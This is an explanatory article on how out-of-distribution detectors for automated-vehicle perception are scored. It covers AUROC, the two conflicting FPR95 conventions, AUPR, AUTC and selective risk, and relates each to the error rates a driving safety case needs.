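# Scoring out-of-distribution detectors: benchmark metrics and the error rates a driving safety case needs

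## What an out-of-distribution detector does and what a safety case asks of it

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a program that runs alongside a machine-learning model and flags inputs unlike the model's training data. In an automated vehicle, the model is usually part of perception, the software that turns camera, radar or laser signals into a description of where the cars, pedestrians and free road are. When the detector flags an input, the vehicle can stop relying on that description and brake, switch to another sensor or ask a human driver to take over.

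Researchers usually rank these detectors by two figures. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input is scored as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen familiar one, and FPR95 is an error rate at the setting where the detector classifies 95 percent of one class correctly. Neither is a rate per hour or kilometre of driving. A manufacturer who has to show that a vehicle is acceptably safe needs to know how many dangerous perception errors pass unflagged per hour of driving at the setting the vehicle uses. AUROC alone is not enough to compute that rate, which also depends on how often unfamiliar inputs occur on the road and which errors are dangerous.

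### Why a model can be wrong and confident

Engineers train a model to recognise pedestrians, rather than writing rules for it, by collecting images, having people label them, and adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The model then tends to work well on new images that resemble the collection, which researchers call in-distribution (ID) images. But no collection can include everything a car might encounter on the road. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, point out that a model learned from examples has no written specification, so its limits are hard to locate, and that nobody can test it on every image its working conditions might produce. They add that its confidence scores can be high when its answers are wrong.

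Part of that overconfidence comes from how the scores are calculated. A typical classifier ends with one raw number per class, and a function called softmax turns these into positive values that add up to one. It raises the constant e to the power of each raw number and divides each result by their sum. Suppose a model has three classes, car, pedestrian and bicycle, and a dog runs into the road. If the raw numbers are 5, 1 and 0, softmax gives the car about 98 percent. There is no "none of these" class, so the three values must still add up to one. Ferreira and colleagues, who also use the example of a dog, remark that softmax is a normalisation step and that its outputs are a poor stand-in for real probabilities. Cityscapes, a widely used collection of labelled street scenes, has no class for dogs, so a model trained on it cannot classify one correctly.

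Inputs can also be unfamiliar because fog, snow or a failing camera changes the picture while the things in it stay the same. An object from a known class may also look unlike its training examples, such as an overturned truck, or a pedestrian in a winter coat if the model was trained on summer images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more narrowly, for samples that belong to none of the training classes, which includes the dog but not the fog or the overturned truck. The wider sense is more useful for driving, because a truck lying across the lane is a hazard even if trucks are a training class.

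### From a score to a flag

The detector scores how unfamiliar each input is, and there are many ways to compute that score. The simplest method reuses the model's own softmax values and treats a low top value as a sign of unfamiliarity, though with the numbers above it would accept the dog as familiar. Another trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, and uses the rebuilding error as the score, because a network trained only on ordinary streets will tend to rebuild a strange one badly. Other methods compare the model's internal activity with activity recorded during training, or run several models on the same image and measure how much they disagree. Ferreira and colleagues decline to rank these methods because the studies evaluate them in different ways and reach conflicting results.

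The last step is the same for any score. The detector compares the score with a fixed threshold and flags the input if the score is higher; otherwise it accepts the input. Lowering the threshold catches more out-of-distribution inputs but also flags more ordinary ones.

Each flag or acceptance can be right or wrong, which gives four outcomes. In the examples below, the detector should flag an input when the model gets that input wrong.

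| | The detector flags | The detector accepts |
|---|---|---|
| The input calls for a flag | Correct flag: a dog crosses the road, the model labels it a car, and the detector flags the image. | Miss: a truck lies on its side across the lane, the model reports open road, and the detector accepts the image. |
| The input calls for acceptance | False alarm: low evening sun gives a street an odd colour, the model still finds every car, and the detector flags the image anyway. | Correct acceptance: a pedestrian waits at a crossing in daylight, the model finds the pedestrian, and the detector accepts the image. |

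A false alarm can be dangerous. Ferreira and colleagues observe that complex vehicles that depend on vision usually have only two default responses to a flag: giving control back to a human driver or braking hard. A handover can be hazardous when the situation demands a quick reaction, and an emergency stop on a motorway may be unsafe. So a manufacturer cannot make a vehicle safe just by lowering the detector's threshold until it misses nothing.

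Two rates summarise the table. The miss rate is the number of misses divided by the number of inputs that should be flagged, and the false alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of inputs that should be accepted. Neither rate gives the number of errors per hour of driving. A camera that delivers ten images a second delivers 36,000 an hour, so a false alarm rate of 5 percent could mean about 1,800 flagged images in an hour of ordinary driving. A miss rate of 5 percent is harder to convert, because it might mean one miss an hour or one a year, depending on how often the vehicle meets something that should be flagged.

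In the evening-sun example, the image was unusual but the model handled it correctly. The flag counts as a success if the detector is meant to find unusual images, but as a false alarm if it is meant to find the model's wrong answers. Ferreira and colleagues favour counting wrong answers, because unfamiliar inputs can be safe and familiar ones can be dangerous.

### Boxes, matches and missed objects

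Much research on OOD detectors uses image classification, in which the model gives one label to a whole image. Driving also requires locating objects. An object detector, which is different from an OOD detector, outputs rectangular boxes, each with a class label and a confidence value. Other models label every pixel, a task called semantic segmentation.

To judge whether a model's boxes are correct, people first draw a box around each real object in the test images. The usual rule then compares an output box with a hand-drawn one by their intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Identical boxes score 1, and boxes that do not overlap score 0. An evaluator picks a minimum IoU, often 0.5, and counts a match if the boxes reach it and the label is right.

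Suppose a pedestrian's real box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high. An output box of the same size, 10 pixels too far to the right, shares 3,000 square pixels with it. The two boxes together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6 and the pedestrian counts as found. If the output box is another 10 pixels to the right, the shared area falls to 2,000 out of 6,000, an IoU of 0.33. The evaluator then records two errors, a real pedestrian with no matching box and an output box with no matching pedestrian. The IoU doesn't measure whether a car would have braked for the misplaced box.

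A real object without a matching box is a missed object. An OOD detector that works by scoring the model's output boxes can't score a missed pedestrian, because there is no box. A test that counts only boxes can therefore give good results even when the model misses people in the road. Object-level scoring avoids this by checking whether the system found each real object.

Some errors also matter more than others. Ferreira and colleagues contrast missing a pedestrian who is crossing the road, which can end in catastrophe, with mistaking a tree for a street lamp, which may not change the vehicle's behaviour. An error is hazardous if it can lead the vehicle into harmful behaviour in the situation where it occurs. For example, missing a pedestrian may be hazardous at ten metres but not at two hundred.

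### The safety case and its standards

The British standards body BSI, in its vocabulary entry *safety case* (2023), defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific environment. The manufacturer makes this argument in a document or, more often, a large set of documents. The top claim might be that a shuttle can drive safely on certain city streets in daylight. The argument breaks this into smaller claims, such as that an OOD detector catches enough of the perception errors that would otherwise cause harm. Test results for the detector are evidence for that smaller claim, and their value depends on how directly they bear on it.

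The stated environment is called the operational design domain (ODD), which covers the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which engineers specify the system. The abbreviation resembles OOD, but the ideas differ. For example, a dog on a dry city street at noon is well inside the shuttle's ODD but may still be out-of-distribution for its camera model.

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, an approach that Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as built around the safety case. Manufacturers must demonstrate that a system poses no unreasonable risk and, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported, that it drives at least as well as a competent human. According to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs,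 Japan's representative had told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on safety cases, safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. That leaves manufacturers with much of the work of choosing numbers and defending them.

Three standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) guide such arguments for road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers faults that make the electronics malfunction, such as a failed chip or a software bug, and assumes that the function would be safe if everything worked as intended. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise without a fault, because the specification has a gap or the technology reaches its limits. Engineers call this field SOTIF, after the standard's title. The standard lists a failure to perceive the surroundings correctly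 among its examples and notes the relevance to machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both standards to AI components in vehicles. It states that applications vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk. Instead, it offers principles for building an argument for each project, with one clause on metrics and the design of thresholds.

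Most perception errors belong under ISO 21448, because a camera model that mistakes a dog for a car is working as trained rather than malfunctioning. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from driver assistance. The perception software of a car on a road beside a motorway wrongly places the car on the motorway, so the car offers the driver hands-off steering, which is meant only for motorways. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something. The team's analysis under ISO 26262 put the function below the lowest safety level, with the driver responsible for checking the road. Under ISO 21448, the same event, with the same severity and controllability ratings, required a further assessment of the remaining risk.

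In ISO 21448, a triggering condition is a specific condition of a driving scenario that sets off a reaction in the system and so contributes to hazardous behaviour. ISO (2022) gives the example of an automatic emergency brake that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. The circumstances that lead to the mistake are the triggering condition, and the weakness they expose is the system's inaccurate perception. An unfamiliar object can be part of a triggering condition, but road signs are familiar on highways, so there is no particular reason for this one to get a high unfamiliarity score.

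OOD detectors are appealing because they might flag hazards that nobody anticipated. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes how the standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and aims to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Engineers can write a test for a known hazard, but for a scene nobody thought of, they can at best hope that it looks strange enough to raise the detector's score.

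An acceptance criterion is used to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO defines it as a criterion representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk, and defines unreasonable risk by "valid societal moral concepts", which tests cannot measure directly. The criterion therefore has to express that judgement in a form that can be checked, for instance as a maximum number of incidents per hour or, from traffic statistics, one accident per given number of kilometres. A validation target is the test result that would support the criterion, such as a set number of hours of driving without hazardous behaviour.

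Abbaspour and colleagues give an example for the software that decides whether the car is inside its ODD, using illustrative figures rather than limits from a standard. The software must classify at least 99 percent of cases correctly and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. It must also compute a confidence score at least five times a second, and if the score drops below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and begin to slow. If testing shows more risk than the acceptance criterion allows, engineers raise the threshold, for example to 0.85, and test again.

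The accuracy percentage and the limit of one error per ten hours differ greatly in strictness. At five classifications a second, ten hours contain 180,000 classifications, so an accuracy of 99 percent would permit 1,800 errors. The two requirements can match only if a whole run of wrong classifications counts as a single error, and that run could last six minutes. A test result for an OOD detector is similarly ambiguous unless the manufacturer specifies which errors are counted, per what unit, and at which threshold.

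## AUROC and FPR95 in image classification benchmarks

Most published scores for OOD detectors come from image classification tests that don't involve driving. Researchers train an image classifier on one collection of pictures, mix that collection's test pictures with pictures from another collection, and measure how well the detector's scores separate the two. This takes little labor because a picture counts as unfamiliar if it came from the second collection, so nobody has to judge each picture individually.

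Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) set the pattern for these benchmarks in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They trained one classifier on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour images in ten classes such as airplanes, birds and trucks. They then showed it CIFAR-10 test images and images from SUN, which covers 397 kinds of scene, and used its highest softmax value to measure how familiar each image was. That value averaged 72 percent on the SUN images, so the classifier was often confident about scenes it had no class for. But it was usually more confident about the CIFAR-10 images, so the AUROC was 0.95.

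Researchers chose AUROC for image classification benchmarks because plain accuracy misleads when one class is rare. If one picture in 10,000 is unfamiliar, a detector that never flags anything is right 99.99 percent of the time. Accuracy also requires a threshold, and the best threshold depends on how much a miss matters compared with a false alarm.

A year later, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, used the same kind of test for a detector called ODIN and reported FPR95 alongside AUROC. ODIN also uses the top softmax value, but first divides the classifier's raw outputs by a large constant and changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score. This change tends to raise the score more for familiar pictures than for unfamiliar ones. The test used a classifier for CIFAR-10 and unfamiliar pictures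 cropped from TinyImageNet. At the threshold that accepts 95 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures, the plain softmax score wrongly accepted 34.7 percent of the unfamiliar pictures, and ODIN accepted 4.3 percent. That is an eightfold reduction in misses, but AUROC rose only from 0.953 to 0.991.

Such figures depend heavily on the choice of unfamiliar pictures. When Liang and colleagues used a classifier for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, ODIN missed 17.3 percent of the TinyImageNet pictures if they were cropped to small patches and 44.3 percent if they were shrunk whole to the same size. Liang and colleagues also held back 1,000 pictures from each unfamiliar collection to tune ODIN's settings, so the detector was partly tuned to the kind of pictures it was tested on. They report that the choice of tuning pictures hardly mattered.

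*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that covers nearly 40 detection methods, is stricter about tuning and uses categories that do not appear in the test. Its CIFAR-10 test pairs 9,000 familiar pictures with six unfamiliar collections. Two of these are "near", with objects such as bottles and apples, and four are "far", with digits, textures and scenery. No method performed best on all the collections tested. The rankings also may not carry over to other kinds of image. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 methods on medical images and found that the leaders on everyday photographs were likely to be a poor choice there. These benchmarks give no reason to expect the rankings to hold for street scenes.

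### From scores to a curve

Suppose a detector gives three familiar pictures unfamiliarity scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two unfamiliar pictures scores of 0.5 and 0.9. With the threshold at 0.7, it catches one unfamiliar picture and raises no false alarms. At 0.55, it catches the same unfamiliar picture but also flags a familiar one. At 0.4, it catches both unfamiliar pictures, with the same false alarm.

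The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off for every threshold, with the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the share of OOD inputs caught on the vertical axis. It runs from (0, 0), where the detector flags nothing, to (1, 1), where it flags everything. AUROC is the area under this curve.

In the example the area is 5/6, or about 0.83. When each unfamiliar picture is compared with each familiar one, the unfamiliar picture has the higher score in five of the six pairs, which gives the same number. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel rated 0.9 or more as excellent on a rough scale that they called debatable and imprecise.

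Because AUROC compares pairs, it does not depend on how many familiar or OOD inputs the test contains, as long as the spread of scores within each class stays the same. It is also the average share of OOD inputs caught across all false alarm rates from 0 to 100 percent. A vehicle could use only the lowest of these rates, since even 5 percent can mean 1,800 wrongly flagged images an hour. Rates up to 5 percent can add at most 0.05 to the AUROC, and the rest comes from thresholds at which the car would raise even more false alarms.

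### Two conventions for FPR95

FPR95 is the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95 percent, so it describes a single point on the ROC curve rather than an average over the whole curve. Its meaning depends on which class researchers call positive.

Liang and colleagues treat in-distribution (ID) images as positive, so a false positive is an out-of-distribution (OOD) image that the detector accepts as ID. Their FPR95 is therefore a miss rate, the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when it accepts 95 percent of ID images. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark of detectors on a simulated spacecraft landing, treats anomalies as positive. Its FPR95 is a false alarm rate, the share of normal inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95 percent of the anomalies. It nevertheless cites Liang and colleagues' ODIN paper among its sources for the metric.

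Both conventions are in current use. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts misses, as ODIN did, while *MorphSNN* (2026) counts false alarms. OpenOOD has used both conventions. The benchmark's first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), treats ID samples as positive. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD samples as positive in the version that replaced it, because the anomalous class is usually the positive one in machine learning.

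Some definitions mix the two conventions. Gutbrod and colleagues state that OOD samples are their positive class, but define FPR95 at the point where 95 percent of the ID data is correctly classified, which is ODIN's threshold. Lu and colleagues define FPR95 as the share of OOD samples mistaken for ID, which is a miss rate, but then describe it as a sign of how prone a model is to false alarms. The pytorch-ood library computes FPR95 with OOD as the positive class, but the source code for `pytorch_ood.utils.metrics` refers users to the ODIN paper for an explanation. A researcher who compared the library's result with ODIN's published table would be comparing a false alarm rate with a miss rate.

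The two conventions also set the threshold differently. ODIN's version requires only in-distribution images. An engineer can sort their scores and pick the value that 95 percent of them fall below, before the vehicle has encountered any OOD input. The other version requires a sample of OOD inputs, and each sample gives its own threshold. A benchmark with six OOD datasets may therefore report FPR95 at six different thresholds, whereas a car has to use a single threshold for every kind of OOD input.

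### Two detectors with the same AUROC

The choice of convention can reverse a ranking. For example, two hypothetical detectors could have ROC curves made of straight lines, again with the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the fraction of OOD inputs caught on the vertical. Detector A's curve runs from (0, 0) to (0, 0.8) and then to (1, 1). Detector B's runs from (0, 0) to (0.2, 1) and then to (1, 1).

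Detector A scores four-fifths of the OOD inputs above every ordinary input, but its scores for the remaining fifth are distributed like those of ordinary inputs. This could happen if it failed to detect one kind of unusual object. Detector B scores four-fifths of the ordinary inputs below every OOD input, but its scores for the remaining fifth are distributed like those of OOD inputs. This could happen if it gave high scores to every street scene at night. Both detectors have an AUROC of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90.

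If each detector accepts 95 percent of ID inputs, the false alarm rate is 5 percent. A then catches 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 81 percent of OOD inputs. B's curve rises five units for every unit to the right, so B catches 5 × 0.05 = 25 percent. If each detector instead has to catch 95 percent of OOD inputs, A's false alarm rate is (0.95 − 0.8) / 0.2 = 75 percent, and B's is 0.95 / 5 = 19 percent.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
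|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| FPR95 as a miss rate (95 percent of ID inputs accepted) | 19 percent | 75 percent |
| FPR95 as a false alarm rate (95 percent of OOD inputs caught) | 75 percent | 19 percent |

Detector A would rank higher in a paper that counts misses, and detector B in one that counts false alarms, even if both papers used the same test data and column heading.

Both versions of FPR95 may also be measured at thresholds far from the one a car would use. Suppose a manufacturer can accept one false alarm an hour, which at ten images a second is one in 36,000 images. (Real false alarms would come in runs because successive images are alike, but this rate is good enough for a comparison.) At that setting, detector A still catches 80 percent of OOD images, while detector B catches only one in 7,200. B is therefore useless to this manufacturer, even though its AUROC is 0.90.

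The usual benchmarks are too small to test directly for a rate as low as one false alarm in 36,000 images. The CIFAR-10 test in OpenOOD v1.5 has 9,000 in-distribution images, on which a detector with that rate would raise an average of 0.25 false alarms.

### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

To find out how much an alarm is worth, one also needs to know how often OOD inputs turn up. If a fraction p of inputs is OOD, and the detector catches a share c of these and falsely flags a share f of the others, then the share of its alarms that are right is

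p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × f).

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is OOD and detector A has a false alarm rate of 5 percent. Among 10,000 inputs, A catches the one OOD input with a probability of 0.81 and flags about 500 of the 9,999 ordinary ones, so about 1 alarm in 620 is correct. For detector B at the same false alarm rate, about 1 in 2,000 is correct. With either detector, a car that braked hard at every alarm would nearly always be braking in response to an ordinary input.

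Detector A's AUROC stays at 0.90 while its precision changes with the threshold and the share of OOD images. At the same threshold, A would have a precision of 94 percent in a test set that is half OOD. If the manufacturer instead moved the threshold to allow one false alarm an hour, A would catch about 2.9 of the 3.6 OOD images that arrive in that hour, so about three in four alarms would be correct.

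The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) accounts for how common OOD inputs are. The curve plots precision against recall over all thresholds. Here OOD inputs are the positive class, so recall is the share of them that the detector catches. *What Information Matters?* (2026) recommends AUPR because AUROC can be overly optimistic when OOD inputs are rare.

AUPR depends on how common positive inputs are in the test set. A detector that guesses at random has an AUPR roughly equal to their share, so Hendrycks and Gimpel report that share next to every result. In their test with CIFAR-10 and SUN, 67 percent of the images were OOD, and the AUPR for detecting them was 0.97. In a test on news stories, with some subjects left out of training, 7.2 percent of the stories were OOD, and the AUPR was only 0.60, although the AUROC was 0.95 in both tests. A lower OOD share tends to reduce AUPR, but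 it may not explain the whole drop because the tasks also differ.

An OOD share of 7.2 percent is still 720 times the 1 in 10,000 assumed above. Later image benchmarks are no closer to the OOD share expected on the road. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues use 45,000 familiar test pictures and 49,000 from one of the unfamiliar collections. Liang and colleagues also report a "detection error", for which they explicitly assume equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar pictures.

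The catch rate and the false alarm rate at one stated threshold would be more useful to a safety engineer, because the formula can then give the precision for any assumed frequency of OOD inputs. An AUPR from a test set that is two-thirds OOD can't be converted this way.

### The Area Under the Threshold Curve

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co*, criticise researchers for reducing OOD detection to separating two classes and giving little thought to the threshold. A detector that scores every OOD input above every ID input has a perfect AUROC, but the two groups of scores can be so close together that a slightly misplaced threshold causes many errors. They propose the Area Under the Threshold Curve (AUTC), a metric that penalises scores this close together.

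AUTC is the average of the areas under two curves, the false positive rate and the false negative rate, each plotted against the threshold from 0 to 1. Lower is better. A detector that scores every ID input 0 and every OOD input 1 has an AUTC of 0, and one whose scores have the same distribution for both classes has an AUTC of 0.5.

Suppose detector C gives every ID input a score of 0.45 and every OOD input a score of 0.55, so its AUROC is 1 and its AUTC is 0.45. Suppose detector D's ID scores are spread evenly from 0 to 0.6 and its OOD scores evenly from 0.4 to 1. These ranges overlap, so D's AUROC is only about 0.94, but its AUTC is 0.30, which makes D better than C by the new metric.

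This result follows from the mean scores of the ID and OOD inputs. An ID input with a score of 0.3 causes a false alarm at every threshold from 0 to 0.3, so the area under its own false alarm curve is 0.3. Averaging over all ID inputs gives an area equal to their mean score. Likewise, the area under the miss curve is 1 minus the mean score of the OOD inputs. AUTC is therefore half of 1 minus the gap between the two means. The gap is 0.10 for detector C and 0.40 for detector D. AUTC depends only on this gap, not on how far the two groups' scores overlap.

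The gap depends on the scale of the scores, and many detectors produce scores that do not run from 0 to 1. pytorch-ood therefore rescales them so that the lowest score in the test becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. An example on the library's documentation page, *AUTC*, uses ID scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. The AUTC is 0.165 when the OOD scores lie between 2 and 3, and 0.045 when they lie between 10 and 11. The AUROC is 1 in both cases because the scores separate the classes perfectly.

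Suppose one of the 1,000 OOD inputs in the example with scores up to 3 had scored 100. Rescaling would squeeze all the other scores into the bottom 3 percent of the range, and the AUTC would rise to about 0.49, nearly the value for a useless detector. A car with its threshold at 1.5 would behave as before. Comparing AUTCs is therefore risky when two detectors compute their scores differently, because a few extreme values can determine which detector gets the better AUTC.

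The concern behind AUTC is still valid. A wide gap leaves room for the scores to drift, and AUROC does not show when a fixed threshold has stopped working in rain. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding, adopts AUTC, arguing that the selected threshold is critical in real applications. But AUTC averages over every threshold in the range, including those no engineer would select. It ranks detector C, which makes no errors at a threshold of 0.5, below detector D, which makes errors at every threshold. Whether that ranking is right depends on how precisely engineers can set the threshold and how stable the scores remain afterwards, and they would have to measure both in the vehicle.

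### What the usual metrics are good for

A researcher who publishes a new detection method does not know which vehicle will use it, what threshold the manufacturer will choose or how often the vehicle will encounter out-of-distribution inputs, but can calculate AUROC without this information. *STOOD-X methodology* (2025) defends AUROC because the choice of threshold cannot bias the comparison. This is a fair point, since researchers who set their own thresholds could pick the ones that favored their methods. A threshold-free ranking is a reasonable start for deciding which of 40 methods deserve further work.

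*SAFE* (Wilson, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) argues for FPR95 instead. Its detector judges individual objects that a perception model has found. Anyone who deploys the detector will have to apply a threshold, so the paper reasons that a figure taken at a threshold gives better insight into how it will perform. On one set of unfamiliar photographs, SAFE lowered FPR95 from 48.3 to 17.7 percent. The argument for measuring at a threshold is persuasive, but the sentence defining FPR95 does not name the positive class, so a reader has to look elsewhere to learn whether the 17.7 percent are misses or false alarms.

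*AnomalyClaw* (2026), a paper on a system for finding visual anomalies, uses AUROC for its main results so that readers can compare them with earlier work. It adds that AUROC alone gives too little weight to what matters in settings such as road safety, and lists other things to measure, including false alarms at high recall and whether a threshold set on one dataset still works on another.

OOD-RL-Bench provides some evidence on how often the metrics disagree in practice. Mittag and colleagues had a trained program land a simulated spacecraft and introduced nine types of anomaly, including noisy sensors, a stuck engine control and a change in how strongly the craft responds. Eight detectors gave each time step an anomaly score. Each type of anomaly had 20 runs of up to 500 steps, with the anomaly starting at step 166. The metrics compare the scores after that point with scores from undisturbed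 runs at the same time steps.

One detector reached an average AUROC of 0.901 when the test compared late steps with early steps of the same run. But its scores rose towards the end of a run even when nothing was wrong, and its AUROC fell to 0.539, close to guessing, when the test compared late steps with the same time steps in undisturbed runs. AUROC measures how well the scores separate two sets of inputs, even if the separation has little to do with the anomaly.

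For eight of the nine anomaly types, the detector with the best AUROC also had the best FPR95. This supports the usual practice, at least for choosing the best detector. But four of the eight were easy cases in which the best detector had an AUROC of 0.997 or more, so the agreement there is not surprising. Among the five harder types, the same detector was best on both metrics for four.

A detector can also rank first on both metrics and still perform poorly. The best detector had an AUROC of 0.919 for the stuck engine control and 0.927 for the change in the craft's response. At the threshold that catches 95 percent of anomalous steps, the false alarm rate was 50.9 percent for the stuck control and 17.0 percent for the changed response. For sensor readings that arrived late, the same detector ranked first on both metrics, but it falsely flagged 84.6 percent of normal steps, compared with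 about 95 percent for a detector with no information.

Mittag and colleagues also gave each detector a fixed alarm threshold, set in advance from normal runs, and counted the steps until its first alarm. The detector with the highest average AUROC, 0.874, took 272 steps on average, counting runs without an alarm as 334 steps. The runner-up, with an average AUROC of 0.839, took 49. The slower detector compares each movement of the craft with a learned prediction, and its threshold was the highest score it had produced on a set of normal runs. Its scores during an anomaly usually exceeded those from an undisturbed run at the same moment, which is enough for a high AUROC, but they stayed below the alarm threshold until late in the run. When the craft's response changed, this detector had the best AUROC of the eight but took 297 steps to raise an alarm, while the runner-up, with an AUROC of 0.899,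 took 27.

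## Detecting unfamiliar inputs versus detecting wrong predictions

The benchmarks described so far don't measure whether the classifier labels each image correctly. The usual justification is that a model works on inputs like its training data and fails on others. A recent tutorial, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), still states as a rule that a model "cannot make correct predictions outside its training set". If that were true, and if models also made no mistakes on familiar inputs, detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting wrong predictions would be the same task.

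Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that the two tasks differ and that a safety monitor should do the second. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) is the true one. An input outside this set is out-of-model-scope (OMS), which simply means that the model gets it wrong. Two networks trained on the same images make different mistakes, so they have different scopes, even though the same inputs are OOD for both.

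If the goal is to detect wrong predictions, an OOD benchmark scores a detector incorrectly when the model is wrong about an ID input or right about an OOD input. The benchmark counts accepting the ID input and flagging the OOD input as correct, regardless of the model's prediction.

| | The model is right | The model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ID input | Accepting the input is correct by either standard. | The benchmark credits the detector for accepting the input, although an error goes unflagged. |
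| OOD input | The benchmark credits the detector for flagging the input, although the vehicle loses a correct output. | Flagging the input is correct by either standard. |

An ordinary street scene in which the model misses a pedestrian belongs in the top right cell. A street in unusual evening light, where the model still finds every car, belongs in the bottom left. The bottom left cell is empty if OOD means a new class, because a classifier can't predict a class that isn't among its labels.

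It is also hard to say where OOD begins. Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test pictures step by step and measured the accuracy of a ResNet, a common type of image classifier. It fell from 93.7 percent on the originals to 80.4, 55.2 and 37.9 percent at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. Any cut-off between ID and OOD on this scale would be arbitrary, but the classifier's prediction for each labelled picture is still either right or wrong.

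### A perfect OOD detector still misses errors

Guérin and colleagues ran 54 tests. They paired test images from each of three datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographed house numbers), with nine OOD sets, and tried each pairing on two networks, a DenseNet and a ResNet. Of the nine OOD sets, three contained new classes, three contained the same images made brighter, blurred or pixelated, and three contained adversarial examples, which are images with small changes calculated to make a network fail.

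One study simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the ID and OOD labels as its output. In the tests with new classes, the detector's median recall of the classifier's errors was below 93 percent, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar pictures. Recall was even lower for altered pictures and adversarial examples, and in those tests the classifier had correctly labeled many of the flagged pictures.

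The brightness figures illustrate this. Suppose a test contains 1,000 original pictures and 1,000 pictures at brightness factor 3. The classifier makes 63 errors on the originals and 448 on the brightened ones. A perfect OOD detector, with an AUROC of 1, flags all the brightened pictures and none of the originals. It therefore catches 448 of the 511 errors, or 88 percent, but also rejects 552 correct answers.

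Even that 88 percent depends on half of the pictures being OOD. If only 1 input in 10,000 belongs to a new class and the classifier is wrong on 6.3 percent of the others, it makes about 631 errors in 10,000 inputs, and a perfect OOD detector catches only one of them. A vehicle's perception model will have a different error rate, but familiar inputs will still produce most of the errors if unfamiliar ones are rare enough.

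Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors. The first uses the classifier's top softmax value, and the second uses an "energy" score computed from the raw numbers before softmax. The third and fourth use the same two scores after ReAct, which clips unusually high activity inside the network. The fifth measures how far the network's internal activity is from its usual pattern for each class. The sixth, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the activity recorded in training and flags any input whose activity falls outside them.

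For each pair of monitors, a statistical test across the 54 cases checked whether one was reliably better. The results depended on whether the target was the classifier's errors or OOD inputs. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall only when the target was errors, and the benefit of ReAct was also easiest to see in that setting.

These comparisons show that the ranking can change, but the paper reports them as significance levels, which don't measure how many more errors the better monitor would catch. Five of the six monitors need a threshold, and the experiment used the threshold that gave the best F1 score, a combination of precision and recall. A vehicle's engineers would have to choose a threshold without knowing which one will work best.

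A monitor meant to detect wrong predictions can also be built differently, by fitting it only to training pictures that the network classifies correctly. The ResNet misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training pictures, and a monitor fitted to all of them treats those 127 as normal. When Guérin and colleagues left out misclassified pictures, the average recall of a simple version of Outside-the-Box rose from 0.75 to 0.77, with precision almost unchanged at 0.68.

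### Selective risk and coverage

A monitor that rejects every input lets no errors through, so a monitor's score also has to account for how many inputs it rejects. In research on selective classification, where a model may decline to answer, coverage is the share of inputs that the monitor accepts, and selective risk is the share of those accepted inputs that the model gets wrong. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold.

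Suppose a model classifies ten images, and the monitor ranks them from most to least trustworthy. The model is right on the first four, wrong on the fifth, right on the next three and wrong on the last two.

| Images accepted | Coverage | Errors accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 100 percent | 3 | 30 percent |
| Top 8 | 80 percent | 1 | 12.5 percent |
| Top 5 | 50 percent | 1 | 20 percent |
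| Top 4 | 40 percent | 0 | 0 percent |

A stricter threshold usually lowers the risk, but the risk rises as coverage falls from 80 to 50 percent, because the monitor rejects three correct answers and keeps the error.

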